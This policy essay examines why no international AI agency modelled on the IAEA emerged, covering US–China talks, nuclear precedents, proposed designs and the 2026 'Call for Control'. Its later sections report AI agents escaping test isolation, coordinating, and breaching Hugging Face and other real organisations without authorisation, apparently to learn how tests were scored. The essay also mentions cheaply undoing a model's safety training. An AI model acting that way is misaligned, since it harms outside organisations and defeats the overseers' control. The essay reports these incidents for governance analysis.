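The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The plan called for exporting American AI to allies and enforcing the chip controls more tightly. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

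WAICO now exists, at least formally. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but not the United States. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Ethiopia and Venezuela.

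According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, the agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims do not include inspection. At the conference that followed, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. WAICO so far resembles the part of the IAEA that promotes nuclear technology.

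China Economic Review describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, though its founding agreement promises to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that AI could not be governed "by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Without the United States, WAICO does not meet that standard, and it has no authority over American developers.

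### The Washington summit of September 2026

Direct talks on AI resumed as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks.

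Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They did not agree to limit any system or to let anyone check one. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

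Their accounts differed mainly over the name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". When reporters asked about the difference, a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi had "seemed to like" the new name, but NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* noted that China did not confirm this.

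The two sides also gave AI different emphasis. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reported that, in China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump played down the subject, telling reporters, "We didn't spend that much time talking about it" (The Irish Times). He explained, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," and added that a country in the lead does not open up its technology.

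The reason Trump gave was that the United States was ahead, not that China would cheat or that inspectors would miss it. His reason fits the case where one country prefers an open race to mutual limits, rather than the prisoner's dilemma, where fear of cheating drives the race. Better verification would not answer his objection, but a smaller American lead might, as might a belief that the leading country could also lose control of its systems.

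A lead in AI can make talks easier, though. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said Trump's confidence gave him "more leeway" to approve discussions with China (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). But Chan considered an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said China remained close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, Beijing would see limits that froze the current positions as keeping China in second place permanently. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

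### What followed in November

Preparations for the next dialogue were more specific than the September announcements. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what people close to the Chinese side wanted. It proposed common risk grades and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

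Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could notify each other of serious AI incidents, each would need to make its main AI companies report them to the government. The two countries would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He suggested that existing AI safety institutes could employ the technical staff. Two national offices with a telephone line between them could do all this without an international agency.

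Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This went beyond the Lima commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi made the broader and vaguer point that the countries should ensure AI always remains under human control.

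On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said US–China competition had nothing to do with the military understanding, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

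The fate of the formal dialogue is less clear. On 24 November a caption in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described it as due that month. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, with preparations running through the trade consultations. The coverage cited here, which runs to 28 November, does not confirm that the meeting took place or give a result. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen therefore produced the only outcome on record for that month, and Bessent's account of it includes no means of checking compliance.

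### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

The failure of the Baruch Plan is good evidence that rivalry can prevent an agency from being created. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. It proposed an authority that would have held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities and licensed and inspected the rest. No state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have given them up once the controls were working.

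Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the Security Council veto would remain. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before they could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building one.

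The commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further in the Security Council. Different terms might not have saved it, because Stalin had made the Soviet bomb an urgent priority in August 1945 and may never have meant to stop before he had one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### Why the same rivals could found the IAEA

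US–Soviet relations when the IAEA opened in 1957 were hardly better than US–China relations in 2023. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in Hungary less than a year earlier, and both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. The main difference was that the superpowers could join the IAEA without giving up a weapon or opening a military site, so neither had to worry about halting its weapons programme while the other continued. Under Eisenhower's original proposal, states would contribute nuclear material to an international stock for peaceful use.

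The Soviet Union still hesitated. In 1954 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that spreading reactors around the world would also spread material for bombs. Moscow joined the negotiations after Washington made clear that it would go ahead anyway. By staying out, the Soviet Union would have lost its say in the agency and left the United States to lead the international supply of nuclear technology.

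The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb, but this shared interest mainly affected the IAEA after its first years. At first the Soviet Union sided with India against strong safeguards, and changed its position only around 1963. China tested a bomb in October 1964, and Moscow was also worried about West Germany. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the superpowers submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made other countries accept inspection.

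US–Soviet rivalry defeated a plan that would have bound both superpowers, but it didn't prevent the creation of the IAEA, which left their weapons alone. The two rivals later worked together to strengthen the agency because they wanted to restrict other states. US–China rivalry is a good explanation for why the powerful AI authority that OpenAI's leaders described was never created. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of an international centre of expertise or a modest register of data centres, since either would have left both countries free to compete.

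### Whether AI has a common threat

The nearest AI equivalent to the spread of nuclear weapons is the spread of dangerous capabilities to criminals and terrorists. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said future talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and non-state actors acquiring the means for cyber or biological attacks. The two governments do have a common interest here, since neither would gain if a criminal group used AI to make a pathogen.

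Turning this interest into an agency is harder than it was with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could keep the bomb from other countries by inspecting them. But the most capable AI models come from American and Chinese companies, and a criminal would get hold of one by stealing its weights, misusing a public service or downloading an openly released model. Preventing this would mean inspecting the two rivals' own developers.

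From 1975, the United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated as nuclear suppliers, in a group of countries that coordinated export restrictions. In AI, the main export restrictions are those the United States imposes on China, and Bessent, in his remark about dangerous Chinese models, treated the other supplier as part of the threat. Before an agency could stop AI from spreading, the two governments would have to agree on which countries and groups to keep it from.

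The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is a more hopeful precedent. It was one of the first things the two governments agreed on after the crisis, and five years later they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the hotline did not cause the treaty. The AI incident channel might play a similar part if officials use it and learn something about how the other side handles failures. It would not by itself give other countries any role.

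### Two positions on the UN

The United States leads in AI, and the Trump administration has rejected global governance of it in any forum, while China speaks in favour of a UN role. In 1946, by contrast, the United States led in nuclear technology and proposed international control, which the Soviet Union refused. Asked on 28 September 2026 whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the UN to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

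The same competition could explain both positions. A government that thinks it is winning has little to gain from rules that apply equally to both sides, while one that thinks it is behind may want a forum where it can challenge the leader's advantages. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked Pax Silica, an American programme to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. According to The Irish Times, he accused a few major powers of trying to "monopolise technological advantages".

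American opposition would keep the leading developers out of almost any agency, even one that only set standards. China's stated position allows for a UN body, but while the United States refuses to take part, China can support one without having to say whether it would admit inspectors.

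## Disagreement over the risk and the lack of a bargain

Even if Washington had been willing to consider an agency, governments would still have had to agree on its purpose, and each would have wanted something in return for joining. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an early proposal for an international AI organisation, argued that a body with binding powers would regulate AI better, but predicted that states would not reach consensus on one until they knew its precise purpose, its members and the issues it would cover. It therefore suggested starting with a forum for debate. OpenAI's leaders had a precise purpose in mind in 2023, but few governments shared it.

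### What the agency was supposed to prevent

OpenAI's leaders wanted the agency to focus on existential risk, but many critics thought governments should first deal with the harm AI was already doing. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI's social effects, and three colleagues argued that warnings about hypothetical future systems distracted from the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Before the Bletchley summit that autumn, more than 100 organisations and campaigners told Sunak that he had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI.

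The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, similarly said in London on 1 November 2023 that when an old man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, the threat is existential for him. She wanted governments to address the full range of AI's risks, a much wider task than OpenAI's leaders had proposed for an international agency.

Governments of poorer countries also worried about missing out on AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. The United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters, and China about 15 per cent. An agency that restricted the most powerful systems might have protected other countries from a danger they had not caused, but it would not have given them computing power.

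Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, argued in July 2026 that the UN's work on AI had dealt almost entirely with how countries receive and use the technology. No multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a frontier developer's work.

One agency could in principle have tested frontier models and helped poorer countries to use AI, but governments with different concerns could also pursue them in separate institutions. Klein and Patrick (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, predicted a "regime complex", or several institutions with separate and overlapping tasks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some researchers thought new institutions were not feasible in the near future and preferred to strengthen existing ones. Governments took roughly that course. A country that cared mainly about discrimination or access could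 raise the issue in an existing forum without supporting an inspectorate.

### Three objections to the nuclear comparison

Belfield identifies three main criticisms of an IAEA for AI: that states disagree about the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself has failed. He answers all three, some better than others.

Some critics say the main powers of 1957 shared an understanding of the scale and nature of the nuclear threat, whereas today's governments have no shared view of frontier AI. Belfield replies that the key states agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. He concedes that scientists have not reached a consensus, but expects tests by national AI institutes to supply evidence, for example by measuring how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

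This is a reasonable answer for dangers that testers can measure in existing models. It is a weaker answer for the agency OpenAI's leaders proposed, which was meant for superintelligent systems that nobody had built. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and warned that the disagreement might get worse. They also noted how little research there was to settle the matter. A recent IPCC climate assessment, by comparison, had drawn on 14,000 scientific papers. The critics were right that governments in 2023 had no agreed danger on which to base OpenAI's version of the agency.

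Belfield grants that a trained model is intangible software, but points out that training one takes expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. If past trends continue, he expects a training run in 2030 to use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did and to draw 5 gigawatts of power. He adds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

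Belfield's answer works well for training the largest models but doesn't cover what people do with a model afterwards. Gomes cites experiments from 2024 in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Inspectors at the data centre where a company trained the original model could not detect this. Belfield's answer therefore supports an agency that supervises a few large developers, as OpenAI's leaders wanted, but gives little support to one that would control every use of the models they release.

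The third criticism is the weakest. Belfield quotes a 2023 article in which Watson said the IAEA had "already failed" as a model, and responds that, according to most assessments, the agency has built agreement on safeguards, promoted nuclear energy and detected violations. North Korea's case partly supports both views. IAEA inspectors detected the problem early, when samples they took in 1992 contradicted the country's account of its plutonium. But North Korea then refused a special inspection, and governments failed to stop it from testing a bomb in 2006.

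That counts as a success for an agency whose job is to detect and report. But OpenAI's leaders feared that a single uncontrolled system might be catastrophic, and early detection is less useful if governments cannot act on it in time. They therefore proposed an agency with the power to restrict deployment, but host states were the least likely to grant that power.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on different grounds, finding that researchers use it for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike, such as learning which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the IAEA, but a government deciding whether to copy it would still need to know whether the same arrangement would work for AI.

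### How assistance paid for inspection

Under the IAEA's statute, a state can ask the agency for help with a peaceful project such as a research reactor. The agency can supply nuclear material, equipment or expertise, and the state accepts safeguards on the project in return. In 1959, for example, Canada supplied Japan with about three tonnes of natural uranium through the agency, and Japan accepted safeguards on it.

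The exchange was smaller than Eisenhower had hoped. The United States and the Soviet Union usually supplied reactors and fuel to other countries directly, so few states needed the IAEA as a supplier. The United States attached its own inspections to its exports and later transferred many of those inspections to the agency.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty greatly broadened the exchange. Gomes cites Klein and Patrick, who describe it as a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology with states that complied with safeguards. Belfield notes that the treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply. A country that accepted inspection also gained some assurance that its neighbours were not secretly building a bomb.

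Most countries that accepted nuclear inspection wanted nuclear technology. Inspectors of frontier AI would mainly have visited the United States and China, which already had the technology, so an agency could not simply repeat the IAEA's offer of technology in exchange for inspection. Other countries would have had to find something else that the United States and China wanted.

### What the designs for an AI agency offered

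Researchers published detailed designs within months of OpenAI's post. In July 2023 Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions: a commission to assess the evidence, a body to set safety standards and perhaps monitor them, a partnership to give more countries access to advanced AI, and a joint research project on safety. The standards body most resembled the IAEA. In August *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation to certify national regulation. Belfield then proposed an International AI Agency, supported by a separate agreement on chips. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed an agency that could agree binding limits on computation with its members.

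| Design | Members | Powers | Reasons to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Undecided between broad membership and a smaller group of frontier states | Setting standards, helping states apply them and possibly monitoring compliance | Money and technical help, access to AI or compute, and possible import limits on outsiders |
| Trager and colleagues | Perhaps a few major players at first | Certifying states' rules for civilian AI | Trade in AI products and chips with certified states |
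| Belfield | Probably US allies, without China | Setting standards, monitoring companies and data centres, and later inspecting them | Access to advanced chips, research and help with using AI |
| *Keep the Future Human* | The United States, China and other chip-making countries at first | Agreeing legal limits on computation and receiving usage reports directly from the hardware | Technical support for members and export controls on others |

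The main incentive in Belfield's proposal is access to chips, which matters to countries that import them. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent the conditions. American companies design the leading AI chips, so the United States would not need to join an agency to get them. China might, because American export controls restrict what it can buy, and Belfield says his agreement would at least give it a way to loosen them. But he expects the agency to leave China out because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and fears of espionage. The incentive would then work mostly on countries with few frontier developers to inspect.

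*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, summarises a scheme that would have given other countries more leverage over the host states. Members would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, much as states can refuse flights from places that fall short of international aviation standards. If the European Union, India and other large markets had adopted such a ban, American companies would have lost customers and might have pressed Washington to qualify for certification. But the importing countries would also have lost some of the best AI products, so each would have wanted the others to commit first.

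The partnership in Ho and colleagues' paper is the closest equivalent to the IAEA's technical assistance. They suggest that access to its AI could reward countries for accepting stricter regulation. They also recognise that a model powerful enough to be worth sharing may be easy to misuse and hard to protect from copying. The IAEA has a similar difficulty with nuclear assistance, but it can at least account for the fuel it supplies.

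Access to AI was also a weak bargaining tool in 2023 because companies were already selling it or giving it away. People in most countries could use ChatGPT without their governments accepting any inspection. Access may be worth more now. Accascina reports that in 2026 the US government took Anthropic's most capable model offline under export controls and then allowed its release to about 100 American institutions. If host states ration the best models, other governments have more reason to want guaranteed access, though they would still need to offer Washington something in exchange.

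The designs gave most countries sensible reasons to join, but offered much less to the United States and China, whose membership mattered most. The United States might have valued a verified limit on China's AI development more than anything else other governments could offer. Belfield's agency would probably have excluded China, the only country able to provide that limit. *Keep the Future Human* includes both countries, but assumes that they can negotiate the agreement.

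### How governments drafted the IAEA statute

The United States led the drafting of the IAEA statute. After Eisenhower's speech of December 1953, American officials worked on the text with Britain, Canada, France, Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa, all of which had nuclear expertise or access to uranium. In August 1955 the United States sent a draft to the other members of the UN and its specialised agencies for comment. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil then joined the original eight, and the twelve governments agreed on a revised draft in Washington in April 1956.

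Delegates from 81 states met in New York that September to negotiate the final version of the statute. They argued most about safeguards. India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, objected that only countries that needed the agency's help would face inspection. The delegates also disagreed over whether the agency could take custody of plutonium produced in reactors it had assisted. Their compromise allowed states to keep what they needed for peaceful work under safeguards and allowed the agency to require them to deposit the rest with it. The conference adopted the statute unanimously in October.

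Accascina says that Washington and Moscow built the agency because they came to prefer that each could see what the other was doing. The statute did little to allow this, since neither had to open its weapons programme to inspection. The American government promoted the agency mainly to spread nuclear technology under its leadership, India wanted help with as few conditions as possible, and the Soviet Union did not want to be left out. These governments never fully agreed on what the agency was for, but each had a reason to sign. This weakens the claim that governments needed a common view of the danger before they could found an AI agency.

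An international AI agency needed a government willing to write a first draft. No government or company appears to have published a draft charter for an AI inspectorate between 2023 and 2025. The AI cooperation organisation that China proposed in July 2025 was not an inspectorate. Researchers and campaigners wrote designs and treaty outlines, but no government adopted any of them as its negotiating text.

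France came closer than most to proposing a bargain. According to Belfield, its national AI commission recommended a World AI Organisation to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. This package might have offered something both to governments worried about safety and to those that wanted access. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, went on to lead preparations for the Paris summit of February 2025. As at the UN, the summit produced assistance, in the form of a $400 million foundation for public-interest AI, but no organisation with binding standards.

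Almost three years and eight months passed between Eisenhower's speech and the day the IAEA statute took effect. At the same speed, an agency proposed on 22 May 2023 would open in January 2027. But the United States, which had the most advanced nuclear technology in the 1950s, wrote the first draft of the IAEA statute. It also has the most advanced AI technology, and it has opposed new international bodies for AI under both Biden and Trump.

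### What OpenAI did with its proposal

OpenAI did not follow its post with a charter, but Altman kept raising the idea. In February 2024 he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that the world needed a body like the IAEA for AI. That July he wrote in the Washington Post that an IAEA was only one possible model. He suggested linking national AI safety institutes and creating an investment fund that countries following "democratic AI protocols" could use to pay for computing capacity. Unlike the original post, this proposal gave other countries an incentive to join. But the article also presented AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, which left little room for China to take part.

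By May 2025 Altman was more sceptical of the kind of licensing he had asked Congress for two years earlier. He told a Senate committee that requiring government approval to release a powerful model would be "disastrous".

At the India summit on 19 February 2026, he again said that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", and that such a body should be able to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances" (Independent on Saturday (2026)). He also said regulation was urgently needed. In the reported remarks, he mentioned none of the powers listed in the 2023 post.

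According to Business Standard (2026), Altman also told the summit that early versions of true superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and that people would probably need its help to work out new ways of governing it. He was talking about sharing AI's benefits and computing power fairly, not about inspection. Still, governments that wanted an agency to supervise the first superintelligent systems would have to design it before those systems existed.

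### Whether the proposal served the companies

Critics have suspected AI companies of supporting distant international rules to distract from rules that would bind them sooner. OpenAI's record gives this suspicion some support. Its post proposing an international agency exempted every model then on sale. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules.

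Companies also had a commercial interest in common standards. Belfield points out that multinational developers would rather not satisfy a dozen slightly different regulators. Accascina thinks an international evaluation would give them a credential to show customers. Some of the academic designs also had industry authors. Ho and several colleagues worked for Google DeepMind, others had ties to OpenAI, and Trager's co-authors included two people from Microsoft. Google DeepMind publicised the first of these papers in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023).

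Other evidence counts against the charge that OpenAI acted only out of self-interest. The rules would have applied first to OpenAI and a handful of rivals, and would have spared developers of weaker models. A company trying to shut out new competitors would more likely have asked for licences that applied to everyone. University researchers helped write the designs for an agency, and The Elders, who had no AI product to sell, also called for one. OpenAI's leaders may have believed in the danger and also preferred regulation that suited their company.

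OpenAI campaigned on specific laws in Brussels and California, but there is little public sign that it pressed Washington to begin negotiating an international agency. This suggests that it put little effort into the proposal, but is weaker evidence of its motives. If the leading developers had lobbied for an agency, the United States might have had a domestic reason to write the first draft of an agreement.

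## Whether an accident was missing, and what the 2026 incidents changed

One explanation for why no government drafted a charter is that AI had not yet caused a serious enough accident. Governments often act on a danger only after it has publicly hurt people, and until 2026 the case for an agency rested mostly on warnings about future systems. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's computer systems without permission. The months that followed are a rough test of whether an accident was all the proposal had lacked.

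### How accidents change policy

The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a government acts when three separate processes coincide: people notice a problem, specialists have a proposal for dealing with it, and politicians are willing to act. He called this moment a policy window. A disaster can open one by pushing a problem to the top of the agenda, but attention soon moves on, and there is rarely time to develop a proposal from scratch. Specialists therefore tend to have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

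In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland counted an event as potentially "focusing" if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The timing matters because nobody has a chance to hide the event or prepare a reassuring account of it first.

The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 fits both theories. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for about fifteen years, so it already had plenty of draft legislation, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Hurricanes also attract attention, but Birkland found few organised groups ready to press for better prevention after one. For earthquakes, seismologists and engineers formed such a group.

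An accident therefore draws attention, but someone still has to draft the text, and the governments whose consent is needed have to want it. People who say that AI governance only lacked a disaster are relying on one of Kingdon's three processes and assuming that the other two were already in place.

### What Chernobyl did and did not produce

Chernobyl is the best example of a nuclear accident leading quickly to international law. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 5 May the G7 leaders, meeting in Tokyo, called for an international agreement on reporting such accidents. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an early-warning system nine days later.

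Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July 1986 and finished drafting two conventions by 15 August. The first requires a state to give early notice of an accident whose fallout may cross a border, and the second deals with emergency assistance. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the IAEA issued guidelines on emergency assistance (1984) and on reporting accidents (1985). States had not made these guidelines binding, so in 1986 the experts could concentrate on turning existing advice into obligations.

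Both superpowers could easily accept the two conventions, since neither allows anyone to inspect a reactor and states may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and even that relies on members reviewing one another's reports. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on reactor design. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

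The IAEA grew out of a speech and an arms race, not a reactor accident. The Windscale fire in Britain, one of the first serious reactor accidents, came in October 1957, about ten weeks after the agency's statute took effect.

By the time Eisenhower spoke in 1953, Hiroshima had shown every delegate that a bomb could destroy a city, and AI has had no comparable demonstration. But even after Hiroshima, the first plan for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed. Governments settled for a much weaker body, the IAEA, which opened twelve years after the bombing.

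### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of actions on their own, broke into its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI had been testing their cybersecurity skills.

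METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Other companies then reported incidents of their own. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Meta also said that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

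The first official responses were national and fairly mild. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Later that month Trump brought together technology executives, who accepted a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in August. The main response between governments was the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up.

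The July attack was a middling focusing event by Birkland's criteria. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could happen. But the known harm was to computer systems, and the public learned about it in stages. Six weeks passed between the end of the attack and METR's account of its scale, and more than three months passed between the earliest Anthropic breach and its disclosure. During that time, the companies knew much more than governments did. After Chernobyl, by contrast, fallout reached Sweden before news of the accident did.

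The attack also came close to meeting two of the conditions under which the UN's Advisory Body said in 2024 that states might need an agency: the prospect of systems that nobody could contain, and systems that nobody could trace to an owner. For several days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the public did not know whose agents were responsible. But OpenAI traced and contained them, so a government that opposes an agency can argue that the incident met neither condition.

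The experts the Advisory Body surveyed in 2024 were least worried about unintended actions by AI systems and unintended interactions between them. The July attack involved both, but it came twenty-six months after the survey. This does not prove the experts wrong, because the survey asked only about the following eighteen months.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, launched their statement at the UN in New York. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories begin with the incidents, writing that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real systems without authorisation. They then cite warnings from scientists and executives. They make three requests:

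- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
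- UN member states should start from the mechanisms they already have and consider founding an international body that could "set standards, enable verification" and call governments together when a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds.

The third request is a cautious version of the agency proposal, without the power over deployment that OpenAI's leaders had wanted. The institution in the Call would "enable" verification, which might mean sending inspectors or only agreeing on methods for national regulators to use. It would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the signatories did not say what the meeting could decide.

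Some news reports made the Call sound stronger than its text, which does not use the word "binding". cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) said the leaders had urged "binding safety measures". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* is more accurate, noting that the statement creates no agency or testing regime and sets no technical thresholds.

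The first request, a rule that every model must pass tests before release, would not have prevented the incidents that prompted it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Anthropic models that breached three organisations were already being tested. The rule might even lead to more such incidents unless somebody also checked that the tests were secure. The incident reporting in the second request addresses the problem better, because companies that had to report a breach within days could not have taken months to disclose it.

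Støre himself made the comparison with the IAEA in Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). He said that nuclear technology can supply power but can also be a dangerous weapon, so the world had created the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, whose controls make it safer. Asked who would take the idea forward for AI, he said he would not settle that yet, and that time would tell whether it should happen within the UN or regionally. He placed some hope in the G7, because an agreement there would include the United States.

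Støre also admitted that progress depended heavily on Washington and Beijing. When the interviewer raised Trump's opposition to regulation, he replied that one cannot begin by giving up. His digital affairs minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, was asked on the radio what an appeal changes. Micaelsen conceded the point but said governments had little choice except to use every diplomatic means they had (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

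### Who signed

The first version had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. Eleven countries were European: Finland, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova. The other nine were Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

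France was not on the first list of signatories, and Stanciuc named it among the major absentees, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. The statement stayed open for signature. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cited the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that 32 states and the Commission had signed by November. Gill did not name them, so his figure does not show whether France joined later.

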